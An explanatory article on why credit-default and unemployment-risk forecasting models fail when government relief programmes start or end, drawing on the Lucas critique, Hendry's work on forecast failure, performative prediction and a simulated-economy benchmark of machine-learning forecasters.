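# Forecasting with AI credit and labour-market models when government relief changes the rules

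## Credit and labour-market forecasts, and what relief programmes do to them

Banks, public employment services and government forecasters use statistical models to estimate who will fail to repay a loan, who will stay out of work for a long time, and how high loan losses or unemployment will go. Most of these models are learned forecasters, meaning that their prediction rules were fitted to past data. They range from logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of facts about a person into a probability, to neural networks. Such rules work as long as the future resembles the past in the respects that matter. Relief programmes, which governments and lenders use to cushion households and firms, can end that resemblance within weeks, and can do so again when they expire.

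American lenders had long seen defaults rise a few months after unemployment rose, and many built their loss models on that link. In 2020, the pandemic closed businesses and unemployment shot up. *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, 2020) describes how the models predicted soaring defaults, but late payments fell because stimulus cheques, unemployment benefits and suspended loan payments kept households paying their bills.

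### The three forecasts and who makes them

A probability of default is the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a stated period, often twelve months. Logistic regression and closely related methods are still the main ways to estimate it, according to *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), though lenders now use newer methods alongside them. In 2025, European banking supervisors held workshops with 13 banks from nine countries. Ten of the 13 used AI to score credit, mostly alongside older tools, and none used generative AI for this, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Staff made the final decision except on some small retail loans.

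*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the credit models in that sample consisted of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no splits, and that no bank let a model keep learning after deployment. So when a relief programme starts, a model keeps applying its old rules until staff refit it.

Estimates of how common such systems are vary. The ten banks made up about two-thirds of the large supervised banks that reported AI credit scoring in production, which implies roughly 15 out of 110. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites more than half of European banks, presumably using a broader definition. Worldwide, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, found that 54% of surveyed firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. Some lenders use models far more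 advanced than decision trees. The Latin American digital bank Nubank uses nuFormer, a large model that first learns general patterns from unlabelled data, for its largest Brazilian credit segment, according to Nubank's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026).

Employment services forecast jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment so that they can direct costly, intensive help to the people most likely to need it. The OECD's *Statistical profiling in public employment services* surveys this practice across countries. Long-term unemployment means more than 12 months without work in Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, and more than six months in Belgium and Sweden. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) analyses 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015, about 15% of which meet Germany's definition.

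The Dutch service's tool uses 20 items, nearly all from an online questionnaire, while the Flemish tool feeds more than 400 characteristics into a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Both examples come from the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*, which also draws on a 2023 survey in which 78% of employment services had some kind of profiling tool and about one in six had one that used AI. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 of 32 European services used AI for at least one purpose by 2025, and that the Flemish and Swedish services listed predicting job outcomes among their uses.

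Some forecasts are of totals for a whole loan portfolio or a whole economy. A bank can forecast its total losses by adding up the expected loss on each loan, which is the probability of default, times the share of the debt the lender would not recover, times the amount outstanding. Or it can fit a single equation to the portfolio's history, typically with the unemployment rate as an input. With this second method, an error in the unemployment forecast, which usually comes from a central bank, a finance ministry or a private forecaster, directly causes an error in the loss forecast.

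### Predictions and the effects of using them

A prediction is distinct from the decision someone makes with it. Hardt and Recht (2021) describe an early example in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used the birth and death records of Breslau to make a table of how many people survived to each age. He showed how to price a life annuity from the table, using the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year. The English crown had been selling annuities at fourteen times the yearly payout, which was too cheap for young buyers and too expensive for old ones. Better prices would have changed the crown's finances, but anyone calculating by how much had to assume that annuity buyers would keep dying at the rates in the table.

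Modern uses have the same structure. Banks use a probability of default to help decide who gets credit, at what interest rate, and how much to set aside against losses. Employment services use a profiling score to help decide which jobseekers see a counsellor first. To forecast the effect of any of these decisions, the prediction must hold under the conditions in which the decision will take effect.

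Suppose a lender is considering 1,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default is 6%. Each wants to borrow 1,000 for a year at 10% interest, and the lender loses 600 on every default. Ignoring funding costs, approving them all should earn 940 × 100 − 60 × 600 = 58,000. But if the 6% reflects a period of generous relief, and 15% default once the relief ends, the result is 850 × 100 − 150 × 600 = −5,000, a loss even though the lender calculated correctly. Nubank's statement that nuFormer lets it lend safely to people whom coarser models would have excluded is also a claim about the effect of approving loans, and it depends on those borrowers continuing to repay at about the predicted rate.

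For jobseekers, the employment service also has to know how much its help reduces the risk of long-term unemployment. If counselling cuts that risk by a fifth, offering it to 1,000 people with a 50% risk prevents 100 cases. If their true risk is 20%, it prevents 40. The service cannot estimate the one-fifth reduction from accurate risk scores alone, because that takes an experiment or other causal evidence, but it needs accurate scores to calculate how many cases counselling would prevent.

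### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks high-risk cases above low-risk ones. Analysts often measure it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates that occur. If a model is well calibrated, about six in a hundred of the borrowers to whom it assigns a 6% chance of default should default.

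A model can keep one of these properties and lose the other. For example, in an ordinary year a model might be exactly right about each of three groups of 1,000 borrowers.

| Group of 1,000 | Predicted default rate | Ordinary year | Relief halves every group's defaults | Relief reaches only the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 6% | 6% | 3% | 6% |
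| High risk | 20% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Total defaults | 280 | 280 | 140 | 90 |
| AUC | | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

When relief halves defaults in every group, the model still ranks the three groups perfectly, but each predicted probability is twice the true rate. AUC hardly changes, so a lender that monitored only AUC would notice almost nothing. (AUC is below 1 even in the ordinary year because it compares individuals, and most people in the high-risk group repay.) At 600 per default, the lender would set aside 168,000 for losses that came to 84,000. If it refused anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, it would also turn away the middle group, whose actual default rate was 3%. When relief reaches only the riskiest borrowers, the model ranks borrowers slightly worse than a random ranking would.

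Whether errors in ranking or calibration matter more depends on how the forecasts are used. An employment office with a fixed number of programme places can fill them from the top of a ranked list, which is how *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) treats the German case. Deciding how many places to fund requires calibrated forecasts, because the decision depends on a credible count of the people who will need them. Rules with fixed cut-offs also require calibration. According to the OECD, the Flemish service puts jobseekers with less than a 35% chance of finding work within six months in a top-priority "red" group, and supports those at 35% or above as capacity allows. If everyone's chances fell by ten percentage points but their scores didn't change, some people who now belonged in the red group would remain in the lower-priority orange group, however accurate the ranking.

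### The main instruments of relief

Forbearance is an agreement or rule that lets a borrower stop or reduce payments for a time without being treated as in default. The borrower still owes the missed instalments later. A payment pause does this for a whole class of loans at once, usually without an application, so it covers people who could have paid as well as those who could not.

Transfers give people money through one-off stimulus cheques or supplements to unemployment benefit. Short-time work schemes support workers before they lose their jobs. The employer cuts hours, the state covers part of the lost wages, and the worker stays employed. In a furlough scheme, the hours can fall to zero.

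### Why a fitted relationship gives way

A reduced-form model describes correlations in observed data without representing the decisions that produce them. The loss models that failed in 2020 were reduced-form. A structural model represents those decisions and the constraints on them, such as a household's income, its bills and its choice of which bills to pay first, and is meant to stay valid when policy changes.

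deRitis put the failure down to a missing variable. Borrowers stop paying when their incomes are disrupted, and unemployment had only been a good stand-in for lost income. A toy calculation shows how the stand-in breaks. Let each extra percentage point of unemployment remove 1% of household earnings, let benefits replace a share r of the loss, and let each 1% fall in income add half a percentage point to the default rate. Then:

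change in default rate = 0.5 × (1 − r) × change in unemployment rate

If r has always been about 40%, the historical data show 0.3 points of extra default for each point of unemployment, and a learned forecaster will estimate that figure correctly. If unemployment then rises by 10 points while a relief programme lifts r to 120%, so that benefits exceed the lost pay, the forecaster predicts 3 points more default, but the equation gives 1 point less. Households still respond to income as they did before, but the 0.3 depended on the old benefit rules. Because those rules had hardly varied, the old data could not reveal this dependence, and neither more data of the same kind nor a more flexible model fitted to them would have helped.

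The structural version's half-point figure is also an estimate, and it would change if, for example, households saved their cheques and fell behind on their car loans.

A structural break is a lasting change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Temporary relief may not cause one, because the old relationship may return when the relief ends, but it will if it permanently changes how borrowers or lenders behave. A policy regime is the set of rules a government or central bank follows. For example, a law that extends unemployment benefits whenever unemployment passes a set level is part of the regime, while the extra weeks of benefits paid in a particular recession are a single action under it. When the rules change, past data may contain many actions taken under the old rules but none under the new ones.

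### Four ways relief changes the data

Relief changes outcomes. For example, a household that would have missed its car payment makes it after getting a stimulus cheque, so a default that the old rule reasonably predicted doesn't happen.

Relief also changes credit records. A borrower who stopped paying during the US student loan pause kept a credit file with no missed payments. That file looks the same as the file of a household that used a relief cheque to pay down its debt, even though the borrower still owes the money. A model refitted on such files would score both as good risks, and the mistake would show up only after payments resumed.

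People also change their behaviour based on what they expect from the next round of relief. Someone who has seen a payment pause extended several times may take on a new loan instead of saving for when payments restart. The Lucas critique, made by Robert Lucas in 1976, is that relationships fitted under one policy regime may not hold under another because people adjust to the new rules in this way.

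Relief also changes the mix of people in the data. Workers on the UK furlough scheme stayed on their employers' payrolls and did not register as unemployed, so the people who did register could differ from the usual intake in ways that age and work history do not capture, for instance because their firms had closed for good. Changes in eligibility also alter the mix. The Estonian employment service's profiling tool uses benefit entitlement as an input, and if a law extended benefits to people who previously had none, the people recorded as entitled would be a different group. When a furlough scheme closes, workers with no job to return to all register at once, which changes the mix again.

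## The theory of forecasts that fail when policy changes

Economists developed most of this theory while debating inflation, taxes and interest rates. By the early 1970s they were using large statistical models of whole economies to compare policies. They estimated how spending, investment and wages had responded to income, taxes and prices, then used those estimates to calculate a proposed policy's effects. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these simulations could not, even in principle, give useful information about a policy's actual effects. He did not dispute that the same models forecast the next few quarters well.

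### Lucas's argument

Lucas wrote the standard approach as a single equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y describes the state of the economy, x represents the policy variables, ε represents random shocks, and θ is a list of coefficients that the modeller estimates from past data. To compare policies, the modeller changes x and keeps θ fixed.

But θ summarises decisions, such as how much of their income households spend and how much firms invest. These decisions depend on the income, prices and taxes people expect, and those expectations depend partly on how the government has behaved so far. A fitted coefficient therefore mixes people's preferences, which a new policy may leave unchanged, with their expectations under the old policy rule. A modeller who keeps θ fixed while changing the rule assumes that people still expect the old rule after the government has dropped it.

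One of his examples is close to a relief programme. Households spend in proportion to their permanent income, the level they expect to sustain. They estimate it from current and past income, because in their experience some changes in income last and others don't. An equation that fits spending to current and past income will therefore describe these households well. Then the government announces a permanent supplement of 100 a year. If households believe it, their permanent income immediately rises by 100 and their spending adjusts in full. But the equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might not last. If households discount the future by 5% a year and the weight on past income shrinks by 30% for each year back, the equation predicts a third of the true rise in spending in the first year and just over half in the second.

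The effect of a measure can depend heavily on whether people expect it to last. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how a tax credit affected investment by treating it as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to disappear have a reason to invest while it is available. Lucas calculated that if a credit came and went often, switching it on would raise the capital stock firms wanted about seven times as much as the permanent-credit calculation implied. For a credit that was typically on for one year and off for five, the ratio was about 4.5.

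He proposed instead to treat a policy as a rule with parameters λ, and to estimate how the coefficients, θ(λ), vary with that rule. He thought forecasters could do this when a government changed its rule openly and people understood the change. If it improvised a series of unannounced measures, as happens with much emergency relief, people would learn the new pattern slowly and their responses would be unpredictable.

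For short-term forecasting, Lucas considered the problem "of only occasional significance", since most behaviour adjusts slowly. He made an exception for measures that people know to be temporary. An explicitly temporary income tax surcharge, for example, would immediately raise the share of after-tax income that people spend, because they would cut spending by less than the tax.

### A default rate under changing relief

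The toy equation from the introduction can be extended to separate the effect of relief from the effect of changed behaviour. Let the default rate in per cent be

d = 1 + k(1 − r)u

where u is the unemployment rate in per cent, r is still the share of lost income replaced, and k is borrowers' fragility. Borrowers with few savings have a high k, because they default sooner when their income falls. All the numbers are invented.

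For years, k is 1 and r is 0.5. A model that uses only unemployment correctly estimates d = 1 + 0.5u. Then a recession pushes unemployment to 12%, and a relief programme raises r to 0.9. The model predicts a 7% default rate, but the actual rate is 2.2%. The lender refits the model on data from the relief period and gets d = 1 + 0.1u. If relief then ends and r returns to 0.5, the refitted model predicts a 2% default rate at 10% unemployment, but the actual rate is 6%.

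| | Unemployment | r | k | Predicted default | Actual default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief starts | 12% | 0.9 | 1 | 7% | 2.2% |
| Relief ends, borrowers as before | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 6% |
| Relief ends, borrowers saved less | 10% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2% | 7.5% |

In the last row, borrowers have come to expect relief and have saved less, so k has risen to 1.3. Of the 5.5-point error, 4 points come from the return of r to 0.5 and 1.5 from the change in borrowers. The Lucas critique is needed to explain only those 1.5 points. The rest of the error in the table comes from leaving r out of the model. A lender that knew the equation and the current value of r would have predicted 2.2% and 6% exactly.

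Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, express the same distinction in terms of individual decisions. A person's action depends on the policy p and on their view of how the world works, ω. If the policy changes only the incentives, the action is a(p, ω), and the decision rule stays the same. If it also changes the person's view of the world, the action is a(p, ω(p)), and an estimate made before the policy will be misleading. In their example, people buy less fuel when a tax raises its price, but they may cut back further if they take the tax as a sign of hard times, if it makes them care more about the environment, or if they join a boycott. Fragility could likewise rise for reasons other than expected relief. If a long payment pause made missing a payment seem less shameful, k would rise even among people who expected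 no further help.

A policy rule can also hide a relationship completely. Suppose the government always adjusts relief so that (1 − r)u stays at 3. With k at 1, the default rate is 4% whether unemployment is 6% or 12%, so a model fitted to those years will show no effect of unemployment. If the government then holds r at 0.5 while unemployment is 12%, the default rate is 7%. A policy rule may also have partly hidden the Phillips curve, the historical link between low unemployment and high inflation. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes McLeay and Tenreyro's view that the curve's measured slope flattened because the central bank's rule changed, making the underlying link less visible in the data.

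Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that the Lucas critique overstated this difficulty. When policy and the economy respond to each other, the underlying relationship is hard but not impossible to estimate. In the example, if relief sometimes arrived a few months late, forecasters could estimate the relationship from the defaults in those months.

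### Hendry's reply

The British econometrician David Hendry accepted that economic models sometimes break down but rejected Lucas's explanation. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000), he split the forecast errors of a standard model into eight parts, including changes in the economy, a badly specified model, estimation error, poor data at the starting point and chance. Most of them add noise or average out. An unexpected shift in the average level around which a series moves produces large errors in the same direction, period after period. Changes in how strongly the series responds to disturbances do much less harm, because they multiply the series' distance from its average, which is sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

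In the example, relief falls on the harmful side of this division even though it changes a slope, because a changed slope also moves the average when the variable it multiplies has a non-zero average. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) shows this algebraically. If unemployment averages 6%, the original relationship can be written as d = 4 + 0.5(u − 6), and relief turns it into d = 1.6 + 0.1(u − 6). The average default rate has dropped by 2.4 points although nobody's expectations have changed. At 12% unemployment, that drop accounts for half of the 4.8-point error, and the flatter slope accounts for the rest. The error from the flatter slope would average out over good and bad years, but governments tend to introduce relief in bad years, so a lender can't count on that.

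Hendry also objected to particular steps in Lucas's reasoning. He pointed out that a new value of a policy variable is not a new policy rule, and that a model that includes the variable can handle new values without any change in its coefficients. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 is a new value of this kind. He also doubted that people can work out the new rule after an unexpected shift, since professional forecasters can't. He argued that sensible people would instead use simple methods that hold up in a changing world, such as expecting the latest change to continue. They could keep using the same method after policy changed, although its forecasts would change.

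These two accounts of how borrowers behave imply different default rates. Suppose that in the example k depends on how generous relief was in the last recession: k = 1 + 0.75 × (last r − 0.5). After a recession with r at 0.9, k is 1.3. The government then announces, years before the next recession, that it will replace only half of lost income (r = 0.5). If borrowers understand and believe the announcement, they rebuild their savings, k returns to 1, and 10% unemployment leads to 6% default. If they expect the same relief as last time, k stays at 1.3 and default reaches 7.5%. A forecaster could account for borrowers who expect the same relief by adding the last recession's relief to the model. To forecast defaults among those who believe the announcement, the forecaster would need to know about it and how far people believed it.

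Empirical work has not settled the dispute. Hendry cited work by Ericsson and Irons that found little evidence of the critique in practice. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, developed a class of backward-looking rules for forming expectations that could explain a similar finding by Favero and Hendry. Rudebusch concluded in 2005 that the critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Lindé had argued in 2001 that the usual test could not detect the critique's effects in small samples.

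Hendry's own simulation supports Lindé's point. Hendry generated two linked series of 120 observations, reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients halfway through the series while keeping the averages constant, and repeated this 1,000 times. Tests for a break detected it less than a quarter of the time. A model fitted across the break sometimes gave the wrong sign for the effect of a shock, which could lead to bad policy advice. So failing to find changed behaviour in past data is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

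### Adding the latest error to the next forecast

If shifted averages cause most forecast failures, forecasters can often recover quickly without knowing why the averages shifted. They add the latest error (the outcome minus the model's forecast) to the model's next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. Lucas described the practice in 1976 and credited it with making one well-known set of forecasts better than the published model behind them. It still had a poor reputation. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that people called such adjustments "con adjustments", and that Hendry, before working out why they helped, once criticised a Federal Reserve forecaster for using them.

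In the default example, the correction works one quarter after relief starts and fails when relief ends. The original model is d = 1 + 0.5u throughout, k stays at 1, and the forecaster knows each quarter's unemployment rate.

| Quarter | Unemployment | r | Original model | Latest error added | Actual default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before relief | 6% | 0.5 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2, relief starts | 12% | 0.9 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
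| 3, relief continues | 11% | 0.9 | 6.5% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 4, relief ends | 10% | 0.5 | 6.0% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 5, no relief | 9% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

In the second quarter, the model's forecast is 4.8 points too high. Subtracting 4.8 from the next forecast leaves an error of 0.4. Relief ends in the fourth quarter, but the forecaster still subtracts the third quarter's error of 4.4. The corrected forecast is then 4.4 points too low, when the original model would have been exactly right. If k has risen to 1.3, the default rate is 7.5% and the corrected forecast is 5.9 points too low. In either case, the method recovers after one more quarter.

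The correction adds error even when nothing changes, because it carries last quarter's chance variation into the next forecast. If the errors are independent from quarter to quarter, this doubles the variance of the forecast error. Hendry cites a study of the Norwegian central bank's model that shows the trade-off. In a single 12-quarter test where the forecasters knew the future values of the outside variables, the bank's model did well, and the simplest method, which assumed the latest change would continue, did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three four-quarter tests, so that more forecasts started just after a break, the simplest method came first more often than any other.

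Forecasters cannot tell from a single large error what kind of change caused it. If a bank processed one month's payments late, the next month's default figures would return to normal, and a correction would introduce a new error. If relief reached borrowers gradually, the error would keep growing, and a fixed correction would be too small. Castle and colleagues therefore look for a run of errors in the same direction and test which kind of shift best explains it. In their simulations, the method detected a change in trend four times the size of the typical random error after one observation more than 90% of the time, and a change twice the size of the typical error after two. They also tested it on UK inflation, which rose above 9% in 2022 and caused large errors in the Bank of England's forecasts. The method worked there until the next break, which it could not predict.

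Unlike Hendry's surprise shifts, the end of a relief programme often has a date set by law, so forecasters can prepare for it. In the fourth quarter, a forecaster who knew that relief was ending could drop the correction and predict 6%. That forecast would still be 1.5 points too low if borrowers had become more fragile.

### When the model itself changes the data

Both government policy and a lender's own model can change the outcomes the model predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative forecast of the economy would alter what people did and so could not be relied on. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies with the forecast without jumps, at least one forecast will equal the outcome it brings about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative,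 Social Events* (2025) obtains related results without this assumption.

Juan Perdomo and co-authors brought this problem into machine learning in 2020 as performative prediction, meaning predictions that affect the outcomes they are about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the notation. In this literature, θ is the forecasting model's settings, not Lucas's coefficients of the economy. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, and Risk(θ, D) is that model's average error on data D.

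A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θₛ itself produces:

θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ

A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that it would produce:

θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

Suppose a lender charges a group of borrowers more when it predicts more default, and higher charges cause more default. The group's actual default rate is 3% plus 0.4 times the predicted rate. The lender first predicts 3%, and 4.2% of the borrowers default. It refits the model and predicts 4.2%, and 4.68% of them default. With further refitting, the predictions approach 5%, which is stable because a prediction of 5% produces a default rate of 5%. The predictions converge because each extra point of predicted default adds less than one point of actual default. If it added more than one,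 the gap between prediction and outcome would grow with each refit.

But 5% isn't optimal. Its average squared error, the usual measure, is 0.0475 per borrower. If the lender predicted 0% and charged accordingly, 3% of borrowers would default and the average error would be 0.03. The prediction would be too low, but the lower charges would reduce defaults, and rarer defaults add less to the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" for reducing error by changing outcomes, and "learning" for reducing it by predicting them better. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces are always consistent with it, even when a different model would do better.

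The performative prediction framework deliberately leaves out changes in the data that the model does not cause. To include relief, one could write the distribution as D(θ, g), where g is government policy. The framework covers changes in θ with g held fixed, but when a relief programme starts, g changes and θ does not. A lender that kept refitting its model might settle on a stable one under a single policy, but each change in g would move the stable point. In the charging example, a programme that halved the starting figure of 3% would move the stable point from 5% to 2.5%.

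The two kinds of change combine when governments act on forecasts. Suppose unemployment is 12%, k is 1, and the government starts with r at 0.5 and adds 0.05 for each percentage point of forecast default above 2%. A forecast of 7% then raises r to 0.75, and the actual default rate is 4%. The forecaster looks wrong because the government acted on the warning. A forecast of about 5.1% would come true, because it would lead to just enough relief to bring default to that level. A forecast of what would happen without further relief avoids the problem, but nobody can check it directly once that relief arrives.

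### Which account fits which case

When relief arrives suddenly, an omitted policy variable is usually enough to explain a failed forecast, as deRitis argued for 2020. Households have had little time to change how much they save, and money that reaches them prevents defaults regardless of what they expected. Forecasters can check this by adding the relief that households actually received to the model. If the error disappears, the Lucas critique is not needed to explain it.

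Relief is more likely to change behaviour through expectations when it is large, repeated or repeatedly extended, and when people can act on what they expect. A household that already spends everything it earns can't save less, although it may be able to borrow more. People may also take a long time to notice a small departure from past policy, an argument that *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) takes from earlier work.

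Hendry's correction suits forecasters who see outcomes quickly and can revise often, such as a central bank that forecasts unemployment every quarter. It helps much less with a twelve-month probability of default. The lender must wait a year to learn the full error, and by then it has approved a year's worth of loans and the relief programme may have closed.

Performative effects are most likely where a score changes how a person is treated, for instance by leading to a higher interest rate or earlier help from a job counsellor. Lenders could separate these effects from those of relief by comparing borrowers whose loans the model influenced with similar borrowers whose loans it did not. If defaults fell just as much in both groups, relief or some other outside cause is the better explanation.

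### Why more data or a more flexible model is not enough

Data on more loans cannot show how default depends on r while r stays at 0.5. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) proves more generally that when a learned forecaster is fitted to outcomes under one policy, its error under another equals the difference between the two policies' effects.

Mixing data from different periods can make forecasts worse. If half the observations come from years with r at 0.5 and half from years with r at 0.9, spread over the same unemployment rates, a model given only unemployment will estimate d = 1 + 0.3u. At 10% unemployment it predicts 4%, when the true rate is either 6% or 2%. A neural network would do no better, because the best prediction from unemployment alone is the average of the two. A model with many inputs might detect relief indirectly, for example from the date or from borrowers' bank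 balances, but the relationship between those inputs and relief may change under the next programme.

Including r solves much of the problem, provided that it has varied in the data. Beyond the range in the data, the prediction depends on the type of model. Suppose the data cover only r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, and a new programme replaces 120% of lost income while unemployment is 10%. A decision tree would predict 2%, the same as for r = 0.9. The equation in the example gives minus 1%, which is impossible, so the true relationship must bend somewhere, but the data do not show where.

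Some policies matter but leave no trace in the data. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* gives an example from monetary policy. Past data may never show how a central bank would respond if the economy left its expected path, because the economy stays on that path. Similarly, a government's promise to rescue borrowers if defaults reached 8% might keep lenders calm enough that defaults never got that high. Records of past defaults would then not show what would happen if the government withdrew the promise.

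A structural model can fill such gaps with assumptions about how people decide, as *DSGE as a Structured World Model* recommends, but those assumptions can also fail. VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises* argues that DSGE models, the structural models many central banks use, lose their mathematical basis when the economy shifts unexpectedly, because people then change their plans and perhaps how they form expectations. In the default example, a modeller would have to specify how expected relief affects saving. Assuming no effect would give a forecast of 6% when relief ended, while assuming that borrowers expected a repeat of the last programme would give 7.5%. To choose between these assumptions, the modeller needs evidence about how borrowers behave when relief ends.

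## Controlled tests in simulated economies and a field experiment

When a government changes its policy, other things usually change too. Government relief in 2020 came during a pandemic, so either could explain why a forecast failed that year. In a simulated economy, a researcher can change one policy rule, keep everything else fixed, and measure how much worse a learned forecaster performs. Wenli Xu built a set of such tests, called DSGE-Gym, and reports the results in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*.

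### How DSGE-Gym works

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is a set of equations describing a whole economy. Households decide how much to work and spend, firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust to balance supply and demand. The model is dynamic because people's decisions depend on what they expect to happen later, and stochastic because random shocks, such as a jump in productivity, keep disturbing the economy. The government or central bank follows a stated rule. Once a researcher has solved the equations for that rule, a computer can generate as many quarters of simulated data as the researcher wants.

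Xu gives results for eight economies. The smallest has 11 variables and the largest, a European Central Bank model, has 230. (Xu elsewhere counts ten, probably by leaving out the European Central Bank model and adding three that come with the code but have no results.) For each economy, Xu simulated 5,000 quarters under one policy rule, with shocks of ordinary size, and trained five forecasters on the simulated data. These were a linear regression, a simple neural network, and three more flexible networks that use the last eight quarters: an LSTM, a transformer and a transformer variant called NextLat.

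Each forecaster predicted every variable one quarter ahead. Xu gave them the next quarter's shocks as inputs, so unforeseen shocks cannot explain their errors. Xu then tested each forecaster on three sets of 1,000 quarters: one like the training data, one with shocks five times as large, and one with a changed policy rule. Xu scaled the errors by each variable's ordinary variation.

On familiar data the errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08. Under the extreme shocks they were up to about 40 times larger. Shocks five times as large make the outcomes about five times as spread out, which explains some of the increase, but most of it has other causes. In the simplest economy the three flexible networks had errors of 3.3 to 3.8, while the linear regression's was 0.25. Xu tuned the networks only modestly, so better-tuned versions might have smaller errors under extreme shocks.

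Changing a policy rule hurt forecasts more when it moved the economy's averages. When government spending rose from 20% to 25% of output and became more persistent, forecast errors ranged from 0.7 to 2.9. When a central bank responded more strongly to inflation, the economy fluctuated less around roughly the same averages, and every forecaster's error was about 0.2. This fits Hendry's argument that shifts in averages cause most of the harm to forecasts.

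Xu then retrained the same forecasters on a mixed set, again of 5,000 quarters. In 3,000 quarters the shocks were one to five times the ordinary size, and the other 2,000 came from four different policy rules. In the economies whose averages had moved, retraining cut the errors after a policy change by a factor of roughly 10 to 280, and by up to 670 in an economy where the new rule made it cheaper to start a firm. In the other economies, errors fell less and sometimes rose. On the central bank's model, the linear regression's error fell by a factor of seven, but the errors of all three flexible networks rose.

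### An economy with a more generous unemployment benefit

The 280-fold improvement comes from the simulated economy whose policy change most resembles a relief programme. In it, workers lose their jobs at a rate of 10% a quarter, firms pay to advertise vacancies, and workers and firms bargain over wages. The policy change raises the value of being out of work, which includes unemployment benefit. Xu raised it from 0.40 to 0.55, on a scale where an average worker produces 1. A higher benefit strengthens workers' bargaining position, so wages rise, firms gain less from hiring, and they advertise fewer jobs. Under the model's equations, average unemployment rises from 6.25% to about 8.9%.

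| Forecaster | Higher benefit, trained on one rule | Higher benefit, mixed training | Extreme shocks, trained on one rule | Extreme shocks, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5.68 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Simple network | 3.35 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | 3.87 | 0.15 | 3.15 | 2.16 |
| Transformer | 4.23 | 0.15 | 3.68 | 2.88 |
| NextLat | 3.67 | 0.36 | 3.07 | 2.92 |

The linear regression went from the worst forecaster under the higher benefit to the best. The model's wage equation suggests why:

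wage = 0.5 × (productivity + 0.44 × vacancies per job seeker) + 0.5 × benefit

The forecasters are not given the benefit, but they can work it out from wages, productivity and vacancies, which they are given. They cannot learn what high wages indicate at a given level of productivity and vacancies from data in which the benefit stays at 0.40, but they can learn it from the mixed data.

The four policy rules in the mixed data included the one that Xu tested, so the test measures how much a forecaster gains when someone can simulate the policy in advance. It does not show how well the retrained forecasters would predict the effects of an unfamiliar policy. Xu released a stricter version of the test that leaves the tested rule out of training, but did not run it. Xu also did not compare the simulated data with equally varied data from a source without economic theory, so the gain may come more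 from the variety than from the theory.

### Swapping in a new policy rule

Xu also asks when a forecaster could handle a new policy without new data. Suppose the economy moves from one quarter to the next according to

x(t+1) = G(x(t), π(x(t)), ε(t+1))

where x is the state of the economy, π is the policy rule, ε is the shocks, and G describes how the economy responds. Xu's proposition is that if G stays the same when the rule changes, a forecaster that has learned G can swap in the new rule and predict correctly. Inserting a new value of r in the earlier default example works in the same way, as long as borrowers' fragility stays constant.

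Xu points out that this holds exactly only for quantities already fixed by past decisions, such as the stock of machinery. When people look ahead, their choices depend on the whole future course of policy, so G changes with the rule and the model has to be solved again.

In the benefit economy, firms decide how many jobs to advertise based on profits from the next quarter onwards. If the benefit unexpectedly rose to 0.55 and everyone knew it would fall back after one quarter, the equations imply that wages would rise for that quarter and hiring would not change. When the rise is permanent, hiring falls at once. The benefit is 0.55 in both cases, so a forecaster cannot tell from its current level which outcome to expect. Xu tested only the permanent rise, whereas most emergency relief is temporary, with an end date that people may or may not believe.

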